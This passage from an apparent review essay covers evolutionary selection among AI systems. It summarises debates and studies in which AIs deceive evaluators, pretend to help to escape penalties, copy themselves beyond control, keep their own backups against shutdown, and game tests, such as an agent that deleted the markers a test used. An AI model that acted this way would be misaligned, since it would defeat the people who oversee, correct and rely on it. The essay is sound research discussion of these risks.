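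By the same arithmetic, it is better to act early. With 1,000 copies instead of a million, there would be only about a 10% chance that any were evasive, and the sweep would leave about one ordinary copy on average.

The paper with this warning recommends centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". That follows from its argument, but it is hard to see how anyone could achieve it now that people can download more than a million models and modify them at home. Its other proposals include tracking modified versions of a model as if they were genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

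### The dog analogy

Müller and colleagues think the example of dog breeding gives false reassurance about AI. People bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have no effect on whether people can control them. Developers, however, breed AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals mainly because people are cleverer.

This could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, and 35 of the 50 more capable ones reliably stop when told to, compared with 45 of the other 50. If the developer keeps only the more capable half, the share that reliably stop falls from 80% to 70%, even though the developer selected only for capability. If capability and stopping when told to were unrelated, the share would have stayed at 80%.

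But the developer can also select for obedience. If a test catches 12 of the 15 disobedient models, only 3 pass, and about 92% of all the models that pass will stop when told to. Selecting for both traits can therefore produce models that are more capable and more obedient than the original batch, provided the test works.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a blog essay that he condensed into a letter to PNAS in July 2026, Boudry argues that greater ability does not by itself make an AI system harder to control. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are no harder to control, although no grandmaster can beat them. This shows that ability does not bring with it a wish to dominate. The example is weaker evidence about AI agents that write software and use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves, while developers want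 these agents to be good at tasks that include finding security flaws.

### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall charge of breeding AI. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour the versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those that attack well. Müller and colleagues think the process looks more like ecology than husbandry because so many people copy and modify models.

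Boudry replies that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from the separate, often unconscious choices of thousands of people. Having many breeders with different tastes should make AIs less likely to all evolve towards one selfish type. He accepts that bad actors may breed harmful AIs, as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but the harm then comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

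Boudry is right that a criminal who modifies a model is still a breeder. This means his argument addresses only one kind of danger, because a domesticated AI can still steal someone's savings. The biologists' comparison with cannabis makes the distinction between breeding and natural evolution even less clear. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred the plant for a stronger drug. Boudry dismisses this as a figure of speech, like the claim that poodles' genes manipulate people by producing fluffy fur. But poodles do their owners little harm, whereas people can keep choosing a drug that harms them, so breeders may select for traits that are against their own interests.

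Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which has so far made deceptive models less likely to spread. He cites the policy researcher Will Rinehart, who says AI companies are competing to improve alignment because well-behaved models are easier to sell. The evidence is that newer models score better on alignment tests, but its strength depends on what those tests can detect.

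### Testing by outward behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS beside the letter it answers, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI grows more complex, people will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, or phenotype, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a tester who runs 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while customers who run ten million tasks a day would see about ten failures a day.

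In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testers will probably see only how an AI behaves, but he calls this normal because breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a breeder who misjudged a puppy had one bad dog, while a company that misjudges a model may have millions of copies running with the same flaw before anyone discovers it.

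### Whether models have interests

The two sides also disagree about deception by AI. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people, which AI could use to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from text by people who lie and so produce lies where a story calls for them, just as they produce declarations of undying love in a romance.

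His deeper objection is that models have no interests. A moth's genes benefit from the false eyes on its wings because they leave more copies when the trick works, even though the moth intends nothing. Boudry sees no such feedback for a language model once it is in use. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler adds that one AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a task and then vanish. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler had argued that researchers too readily pictured advanced AI as a single mind with its own aims.

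Drexler's point is good evidence against assuming that an AI must want to survive, but it does not show that nothing in AI has a stake like the moth's. Parameters and training procedures, like genes, are not whole systems, yet they can multiply because of how the products built from them behave. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from its chatbot, then restored it for paying customers within days after users who had grown attached to it protested. The model did not need to want to be restored for this to happen. By Boudry's own standard, the feedback exists wherever a model's manner affects whether people keep it, though so far it depends on human choices.

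Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception is worrying in practice. He also accepts that natural selection in the wild could give AIs real drives, but he expects this to take millions of rounds.

### Computer worms and the precautionary principle

Müller and colleagues address how soon AIs could begin to reproduce by themselves, replying that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instruction. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions. Anthropic has since disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), that its models broke into outside systems during tests.

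Boudry himself finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses and worms, a natural experiment in self-copying software, have been spreading for decades. Some alter their own code, but defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts.

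The experiment is less informative than he suggests, because *The Selfish Machine* counts most computer viruses as marginal cases on the grounds that they don't mutate and people write the new versions. It does show that defenders can cope with self-copying software that changes only as fast as people rewrite it. Parasites that depend on a single host species tend to die out with it, but a parasite that can live elsewhere can survive the host's extinction. Biologists blame a fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian for the presumed extinction of about 90 species. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would be more like the single-host parasite, and one that could do without them would be more like the fungus.

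The reply also invokes the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration adopted for environmental protection. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason for governments to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think evolving AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues argue that policy must address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

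Boudry answers that caution also harms people. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from coal smoke, and several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He concedes that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and persistent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for irreversible catastrophes. The disagreement matters most for measures with large downsides, such as a ban on downloadable models, and little for a ban on releasing self-copying agents, which both sides support and which would have almost no downside for the public.

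### One evolutionary individual

Both sides picture humans and AIs as separate populations, one of which might control the other. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that the two could instead one day form a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of plants and animals. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative but see early signs of it in people's growing dependence on AI and in how the two influence each other.

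In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey reserves the term "major evolutionary transition" for changes that create a new unit on which selection can act, so dependence between humans and AI would not be enough. The parts of the new unit have to reproduce together, as mitochondria are passed on with the cell that contains them. Today's AI is far from this, since a person having children does not increase the number of copies of their assistant. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) also considers a route without a merger, in which a lineage builds something new into its own system of reproduction and inheritance.

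Merging with AI could end the competition, but humans could still lose power. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that had perhaps thousands of genes. Human mitochondria keep only 37, and although they are extremely numerous, they cannot live outside the cell. In a merger with AI, humans could be the partner that becomes dependent in this way.

### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree most about how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues think current research is edging towards uncontrolled evolution, and they asked in April whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled AI from the start. They replied that they had meant that people knew how such diseases arise and could have regulated the risks.

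In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a way to make this question measurable. They would check whether each AI system can start new copies of itself, whether its changes persist in those copies, whether it can vary, whether something selects among the variants, and whether it can act on the outside world. An agent that keeps notes between tasks and uses the web already has some of these properties, though a person may still have to start each copy. Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's ancestry and to bar agents from buying their own computing power.

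The other dispute is about who controls copying. Boudry counts everyone who picks a model as a breeder, while his opponents think control is already weak when thousands of strangers choose. For now people make most of these choices, so his description is more accurate, but that doesn't mean they are choosing well or will continue to choose.

Neither side believes that selection alone makes AIs selfish or that letting AIs evolve unsupervised is safe. Their dispute therefore mainly affects premise 2 of the general argument, which concerns selfish traits. Both sides would ban the release of self-copying agents. Boudry expects one to get out eventually, so he wants docile AIs ready to hunt it down.

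## An experiment with language models competing in a market

The examples in the dispute over breeding were mostly dogs, potatoes and computer worms. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, instead had language models compete and recorded which ones spread. In one of their two markets, agents that usually gave wrong answers took over, although the agents had no information about the payments and none was trying to cheat.

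### The two markets

Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents had no calculator, and the team had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through the calculation only in the text it wrote.

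Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the first market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 and length was free. In the second, errors were free but each token of output cost 1 unit. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a new agent with 1,000 units. The prompts therefore met Lewontin's conditions.

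Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told the payment rules or that bankruptcy was possible. The agents had no memory and received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they could not have planned to exploit the rules.

### One agent's accounts

Where errors cost money, an agent can expect to earn

100 − 500 × share of answers that are wrong

in each round, so it has to be right 80% of the time to break even. The agents started at about 37%. At that rate an agent loses 215 units a round and is bankrupt in about five rounds.

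Where length costs money, it earns

100 − number of tokens written

and breaks even at 100 tokens. The agents started at an average of 309, which also leads to bankruptcy in about five rounds. Accuracy does not appear in this formula at all.

Suppose a careful agent writes 450 tokens and is right 94% of the time, while a terse one writes 80 tokens and is right 10% of the time.

| | Careful agent | Terse agent |
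|---|---|---|
| Profit per round where errors are fined | +70 | −350 |
| Profit per round where length is charged | −350 | +20 |

An agent that loses 350 a round is likely to be bankrupt by the third round. In the second market, the careful agent goes bankrupt this way, while the terse agent stays in business and provides the prompts for the careful agent's replacements.

### Results and the neutral condition

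Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no payments or bankruptcies. In each neutral round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. No prompt had an advantage, so any steady change would have to come from the rewriting. In the Price equation, such a change would be transmission rather than selection.

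| | Round 1 | Round 25, errors fined | Round 25, length charged | Round 25, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 309–312 | 443 | 160 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which is a lot for a condition without selection. The rise was not statistically significant after the team corrected for running 12 tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real drift. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when rewriting them, and more elaborate prompts produce longer and better working.

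It is therefore safer to compare each market with the neutral condition than with its own first round. By that comparison, the rise in accuracy in the first market and the falls in accuracy and length in the second can be attributed to selection. The longer answers in the first market can't be, because 443 tokens was not significantly more than 383.

Accuracy in the first market rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition, so rewriting alone could account for about half of the rise. It probably accounts for less, since bankruptcies in that market were rarer than the random removals in the neutral condition and the prompts were rewritten fewer times. In the second market, selection lowered accuracy despite the upward drift from rewriting, leaving it 57 points below the neutral condition.

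The second market was still adapting in the last round. The average agent, at 160 tokens, was still losing 60 units a round, though its starting balance would have covered those losses for 16 rounds.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell sharply in the second market, even though there was no charge for accuracy. Biologists call two traits correlated if they tend to change together because they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Accuracy and response length are correlated here because a language model does long multiplication much better when it writes out the steps. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between them was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from the markets.

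The evolved prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" where errors cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where length cost money. An agent told to be silent can't write out its working, so it guesses.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because they already knew about this correlation, so the experiment is a clean demonstration but not a surprising one. Correlations that nobody expects would be more worrying. The team points to earlier research in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. A market that favoured a harmless-looking habit could spread a harmful one along with it, and buyers might not know until much later.

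Selection in the second market also removed most of the variety. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same one of the 20 founders. This never happened in the neutral runs, which lost agents at almost the same rate but kept an average of 6.7 founding lineages, compared with 5.1 in the first market. Agents descended from one prompt probably share its weaknesses, so a buyer who switched from one bad agent to another would often get the same bad answer.

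### What checking answers would change

The experiment supports Hendrycks on one point, that a population of AI agents can change for the worse without any agent intending it, receiving feedback or knowing the rules. Pilgrim and colleagues say the outcome resembles the selfish behaviour he describes. It does in his broad sense of "selfish", since the agents collected money for useless answers, but none of them resisted removal or tried to gain anything.

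The experiment provides much less evidence about AI displacing people. Humans wrote the payment rules and the program did the copying, so the experiment fits the breeder scenario, with a breeder who selects carelessly. No agent copied itself or competed with a person. The agents barely competed with one another, since one agent's income did not depend on what the others did. The team accepts that the design is close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. They tested only one model on one kind of task.

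A buyer who checked the answers could reverse the result, but careful work would survive only if the buyer paid more for it than it cost to produce. If the buyer in the second market paid the same 100 units, but only for right answers, the careful agent would lose 356 a round and the terse one 70, so the terse agent would still win. At 500 units per right answer, the careful agent would gain 20 a round and the terse one would lose 30.

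*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same mechanism, with payment for success. Its agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem, and each winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it. Solving the problem earned money, which flowed back to the agents whose steps had helped. The system replaced bankrupt agents and made altered copies of rich ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on a small Llama model improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run and to 43.9% on average. A single agent using the same model without restrictions scored 51.9%.

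Arithmetic is among the easiest work to check. Legal advice and research summaries are much harder to check, and most AI users pay for length, directly or indirectly. The second market is therefore a reasonable warning about work that buyers can't or don't judge.

### Audiences that cannot check

Two other teams studied buyers of that kind, although neither let a population of agents evolve. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages, an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model further on the winner. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

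The harmful messages mostly remained rare. After one form of training, a Llama model's sales pitches beat those of the untrained version about 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest relative increase was in a Qwen model's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while it fell in the Llama model's posts. So training for approval usually made the models somewhat less honest, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task.

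In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language model agents bid for contracts. A client, also a language model, chose between two bidders based only on their statements, without seeing what either could really do. After one session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5, with no guidance on whether to deceive, went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%. The share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%.

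The claim in the paper's title, that deception wins, seems too strong. GPT-5 was already deceiving the client in 94% of sessions when it was winning almost nothing, so it must have learned something besides lying. Agents that revised their instructions with honesty as the goal could also win often, though they did not stop deceiving altogether. Their methods worked less well on new contracts, which is better evidence for the claim. These agents saw their results and adjusted to them, but bad answers spread in the arithmetic markets even though the agents there could not do this.

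### Cooperation over generations

Selection can also favour behaviour that people would welcome. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one agent may give resources to another, and the recipient gets double the amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o.

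Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of five runs, those in which the first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average. The agents knew the rules, including that the best half would survive, so they could reason about which strategies would help them survive. Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that Claude's new strategies were simply more generous than the ones they were based on. A neutral condition like the one in the arithmetic experiment would have helped settle this.

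These models are now old, and the ranking has not lasted. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Strategies that scored well then spread through a population of 12 until one attitude had taken over. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model.

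The aggressive type did better when it began with eight of the 12 places and the program reversed 10% of moves at random. It then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. But with two-thirds of the places at the start, it would have taken over in about 67% of runs by chance alone, so selection hardly helped it.

Results were worse in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others whose assistants earned more. In groups of 64, selfish assistants came to dominate and everyone ended up poorer.

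One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a common fund, which doubles it and divides the result equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half a unit from its own contribution. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 units, although everyone would still double their money if all 64 contributed. The simulated users did the selecting here, and each chose sensibly for himself. Having many human breeders therefore gives no protection when the harm from each choice falls mainly on other people.

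### Models that copy themselves

In all these experiments, an outside program or a simulated user did the copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, instead built very small language models that reproduce by writing out the program that trains their successors. Their occasional writing errors act as mutations. A population of 100 competed under a fixed computing budget. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Hintze judges that large models cannot yet reproduce by training their offspring, for technical and economic reasons.

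The models lost abilities that selection did not reward, much as they lost accuracy in the second market. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of the questions about them. In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents only by how few resources they used to reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parental places in the seventeenth generation. Those offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the eighteenth.

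## A mathematical model of humans and AIs evolving together

Nobody stood to gain or lose from what the models did in those experiments. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, MIT researchers Lo and Zhao build a mathematical model in which AI behaviour affects how fast the human population grows, and people affect which AIs multiply. They find that selection can favour AIs that help people, if people support only those AIs and the AIs cannot easily do without that support. Butler also expected selection to favour helpful machines while they needed us.

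### Copies, shocks and repairs

The model counts AIs in instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference AI model. Each instance belongs to a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

In a normal cycle, an instance earns enough to pay for m new instances. It can spend everything on copying, or give up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the first choice "self-directed" and the second "aligned". This is a narrow meaning of "aligned", so "helpful" is a better word for it.

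In each cycle, a shock hits every instance at once with probability p. The shock could be a flaw in shared weights or a power failure. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so their targeting is perfect when s is 1 and no better than guessing when s is 0.5. Each instance that people restore leaves hH copies. Every instance, restored or not, leaves another hA copies through its lineage's own means, such as backups on servers the lineage controls.

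| Average copies left | Normal cycle | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | m × (1 − c) | s × hH + hA |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s) × hH + hA |

Helping therefore costs something in most cycles and pays off in the rare bad ones, as insurance does.

### Why mixed lineages grow fastest

A population's growth over many generations is the product of its growth in each one, so a single generation in which no one reproduces wipes it out. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give an example in *Alignment by Socialization*. In 80% of generations, only the copies that carry out their task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only the copies that obey a rule of conduct do. A copy that always carries out its task reproduces 80% of the time, but a lineage made up entirely of such copies dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies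 choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each copy then reproduces only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The underlying model comes from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* by Brennan and Lo (2012), who developed it to explain why people often make decisions that look random and unwise.

The same thing happens when helping serves as the insurance. Suppose helping uses 10% of resources, shocks come once in 50 cycles, and the lineage cannot restore itself. Suppose also that people target perfectly and leave one copy of each instance they restore.

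| Helpful share of the lineage | Part that survives the shock | Growth factor in a normal cycle, if pure self-direction is 1 | Size after 50 cycles, if the best is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.99 | 82 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 100 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.96 | 73 |
| 100% | all | 0.90 | 8 |

A lineage that always helps is safe but falls far behind, and one that never helps disappears. Raising the helpful share f adds to long-run growth at the rate p ÷ f, because more of the lineage survives shocks. It also reduces growth at the rate (1 − p) × c ÷ (1 − cf), because the lineage copies itself more slowly the rest of the time. Growth is highest when the two rates are equal, which happens at f = p ÷ c = 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or 20%.

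### Mistakes and self-restoration

Real people make mistakes about which systems help them, and real systems have backups. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

where r = 2s − 1 measures how much likelier people are to restore a helpful instance than a self-directed one. If the result is negative the share is 0, and if it exceeds 1 the share is 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is the protection that self-directed instances get free because people restore some of them by mistake, and the third is the protection the lineage provides for itself.

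With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the results are:

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (hA/hH) | Calculation | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.1225 | about 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 − 0.1225 − 0.0613 | under 2% |
| 0.9 | about 0.063 | 0.2 − 0.1225 − 0.0775 | 0% |

An error rate of one in ten cuts help by more than half. At that rate, a lineage that can do about a sixteenth as much for itself as people can do for it has no reason to help at all. If accuracy falls below about 86%, even a lineage with no backups stops helping. Even with perfect accuracy, help stops once a lineage can do about a fifth as much for itself as people can do for it.

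Faster training makes help rarer, because a shock is less likely to fall within any one cycle. If shocks come about once in 50 years, p is 0.02 for a yearly cycle and about 0.005 for a three-month cycle. If helping still takes a tenth of each cycle's resources, the share that helps under perfect targeting falls from 20% to 5%.

Rewards in normal times work much better than repairs after disasters. Suppose people also give the instances they favour extra resources worth a fraction B of a normal cycle's yield. Once r × B is at least c, the reward makes up for the resources used in helping in every cycle, so selection always favours helping. With 90% accuracy, if helping uses 10% of a normal cycle's yield, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Customers already pay for AI they find useful, so rewards may well be the more realistic way for helpfulness to spread.

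### Benefits that every lineage shares

If people cannot tell who helps them, so that s is 0.5, selection favours AIs that do not help at all. This is true even if AIs depend entirely on people, just as fishing crews overfish even though they depend on fish. Suppose one lineage improves public health, and a larger and healthier population becomes better at repairing AI systems. Its rivals get the same repairs without contributing to public health, so the helpful lineage falls behind them in every normal cycle.

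Selection can also weaken the dependence itself, because a lineage can spend resources on its own means of recovery instead of on people. With 90% accuracy, a cost of 10% and an hH of 1, each unit of resources spent on helping people brings a lineage 8 units of extra restoration. If a unit spent on its own backups brings 7, selection favours helping people and spending nothing on backups. If better technology raises the return on backups to 9, the lineage switches entirely to backups and abruptly stops helping.

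AIs' dependence on people can also fade without new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each instance can expect less of it as AIs multiply. A lineage whose self-restoration starts at half a percent of what people provide would reach the 0.063 threshold after growing about thirteenfold. If AIs can keep growing without human repairs, they eventually stop helping people permanently.

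### Who pays for checking

Finding out which AIs deserve support takes effort. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who support AIs at random. Everyone may benefit when AIs behave well, but only the people who check make this effort. If both groups benefit equally, the people who check leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and so does the AIs' helpfulness.

Checking can survive if the people who do it get enough of the benefit themselves, but it needs a critical mass. In the example with no self-restoration, suppose people who check are right 95% of the time. They would have to make about 79% of the decisions before overall accuracy was high enough for AIs to help at all. Anyone who started checking before then would put in the effort and get no benefit.

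Plants have faced a similar problem. Clover and its relatives feed bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. The bacteria can divide within hours, while the plants take months or years to reproduce, so bacteria that take the food without supplying nitrogen can evolve quickly. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* describes how one such plant suppresses these bacteria. The plant benefits directly because it avoids wasting its own resources. People may lack such a private benefit when the whole world shares the gains from a well-behaved AI.

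These partnerships can also break down. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* examines soils that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years. Clover's preferred bacteria had become rarer and less helpful, and each change accounted for roughly half of the benefit the plants had lost.

The human half of the model is less convincing than the AI half. People do not inherit a fixed habit of checking or not checking, and they can change their behavior within their own lifetimes. A government can also tax everyone to pay inspectors, as many do for food safety. But the free-rider problem can return between countries, since each would prefer that the others paid.

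### Penalties and evasion

People can also restrict AIs directly, by denying them computing power or refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao model this separately, without shocks. Evaluators try to identify the self-directed AIs and reduce the number of copies those AIs leave, but they misjudge 10% of each kind of AI. As before, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%. An AI can instead give up 15% of its growth to look helpful, or 20% to copy itself where people have no control.

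| Growth factor, if an unpenalised self-directed AI has 1 | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Helpful AIs grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A lighter penalty doesn't deter self-direction, and a heavier one hurts helpful AIs too. This is because evaluators wrongly punish a tenth of the helpful AIs, while AIs that put resources into fooling the evaluators escape the penalty. Müller and colleagues warned that strict control selects for evasion. In this model it does, and it also harms honest AIs.

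Better evaluation changes the result. Pretending wins only if the penalty exceeds

(cost of pretending − cost of helping) ÷ (error rate × (1 − cost of helping))

which is 0.05 ÷ 0.09, or about 56%. If evaluators misjudged 5% of AIs instead of 10%, the limit would be 111%, and no penalty can be that large. Regulators who want to punish harshly should therefore first make sure they can identify the offenders.

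Selection can also favour deception in other models of AI evolution. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. If fooling the evaluators gets an AI more computing power than its real ability would, selection favours ability and deception together. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most simulated strategies for aligning AIs ended with deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. Combining more capable evaluators with tests that adapted to the models gave much safer results.

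Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. AIs would then be unable to gain computing power by charming a judge, but they can cheat on objective tests too. Lo and Zhao mention an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test used to detect it.

Good behaviour produced by penalties may not last after people lift them. If helping puts AIs at a 5% disadvantage in each cycle and people then support AIs at random, the ratio of helpful to self-directed AIs falls by about 92% over 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation. The decline is much slower if people still restore AIs selectively. In three simulations of this kind, the helpful share was still at least 87% on average after one human generation, but it was falling towards a long-run level of between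 20% and 48%, which it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach. People could not infer much about that long-run level from finding mostly helpful AIs a few years after the penalties ended, but they would have centuries to react.

Training can also undo good behaviour. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, an agent learns from experience when to follow a rule of conduct. Later training that rewards only finished tasks gradually reverses what it learned. The longer the agent has learned from people, the more such training a complete reversal takes, though the agent can start breaking the rule in individual cases well before then.

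People can restrict AIs only while they can manage without them. Lo and Zhao assume that people who keep independent skills leave fewer descendants while AI works, but survive when it fails. Suppose they leave 30% fewer, and AI fails in 1% of cycles. Over a generation of 50 cycles, there is a 39% chance of at least one failure, and selection favours everyone keeping the skills. If AI fails in only 0.1% of cycles, the chance falls to about 5%, and only 16% of people keep them. More reliable AI therefore leads to a loss of control similar to that in *Gradual Disempowerment*. This result depends on the extreme assumption that people without the skills leave no descendants in a generation when AI fails.

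### When humans survive

Selection may favour some help, but less than people need. In the model, human numbers grow at a rate of their own, plus the effect of AI. Helpful actions raise human growth and self-directed ones lower it, and both effects become stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If there is no upper limit to this influence, people need

helpful share > harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

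where benefit and harm are the effects of one helpful and one self-directed action. If a helpful action does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, the share has to exceed one third. The 20% that selection favours in the best case above is not enough. It would be enough only if a helpful action did more than four times as much good as a self-directed one did harm. The requirement is lower if AI's influence has a ceiling, because people's own growth can then make up for some of the harm.

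Suppose also that the AI population would outgrow the human population even without human help. If the helpful share is above the requirement, both populations grow without limit. If the share is below the requirement, human numbers eventually fall towards zero, even though the AIs still do some good. Coexistence here means only that human numbers keep growing. AIs might still vastly outnumber people, and the model does not describe who makes the decisions.

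Luck can determine the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population was better at restoring AIs, which made helping more worthwhile. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 histories from the same starting point, changing only the timing of the shocks. Within ten human generations, the helpful share had risen above the requirement in 52% of them. In one of these, five shocks in the first human generation held the AI population down while human numbers grew. In another history, only one shock came early, the AIs multiplied too fast, and people declined.

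The outlook for humans is better if AIs cannot restore themselves at all. As human numbers fall, people can repair fewer AIs, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. Fewer AIs do less harm to people, so human numbers can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such AIs cannot drive human numbers to zero, provided that AI's effect on human growth is limited and the capacity for repairs falls to zero as the human population does.

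This protection is weaker than it sounds. It allows a terrible fall in human numbers, as long as they don't go all the way to zero. It also requires that AIs have no ability whatever to restore themselves. An AI population that grows by half in each normal cycle multiplies more than 400 million times over 49 cycles. If shocks come once in 50 cycles and even one instance in 100 million survives each of them unaided, the population still grows in the long run and the proof no longer applies. (In practice it would run out of chips and electricity first, but the model includes no such limit.)

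### The assumptions behind the model

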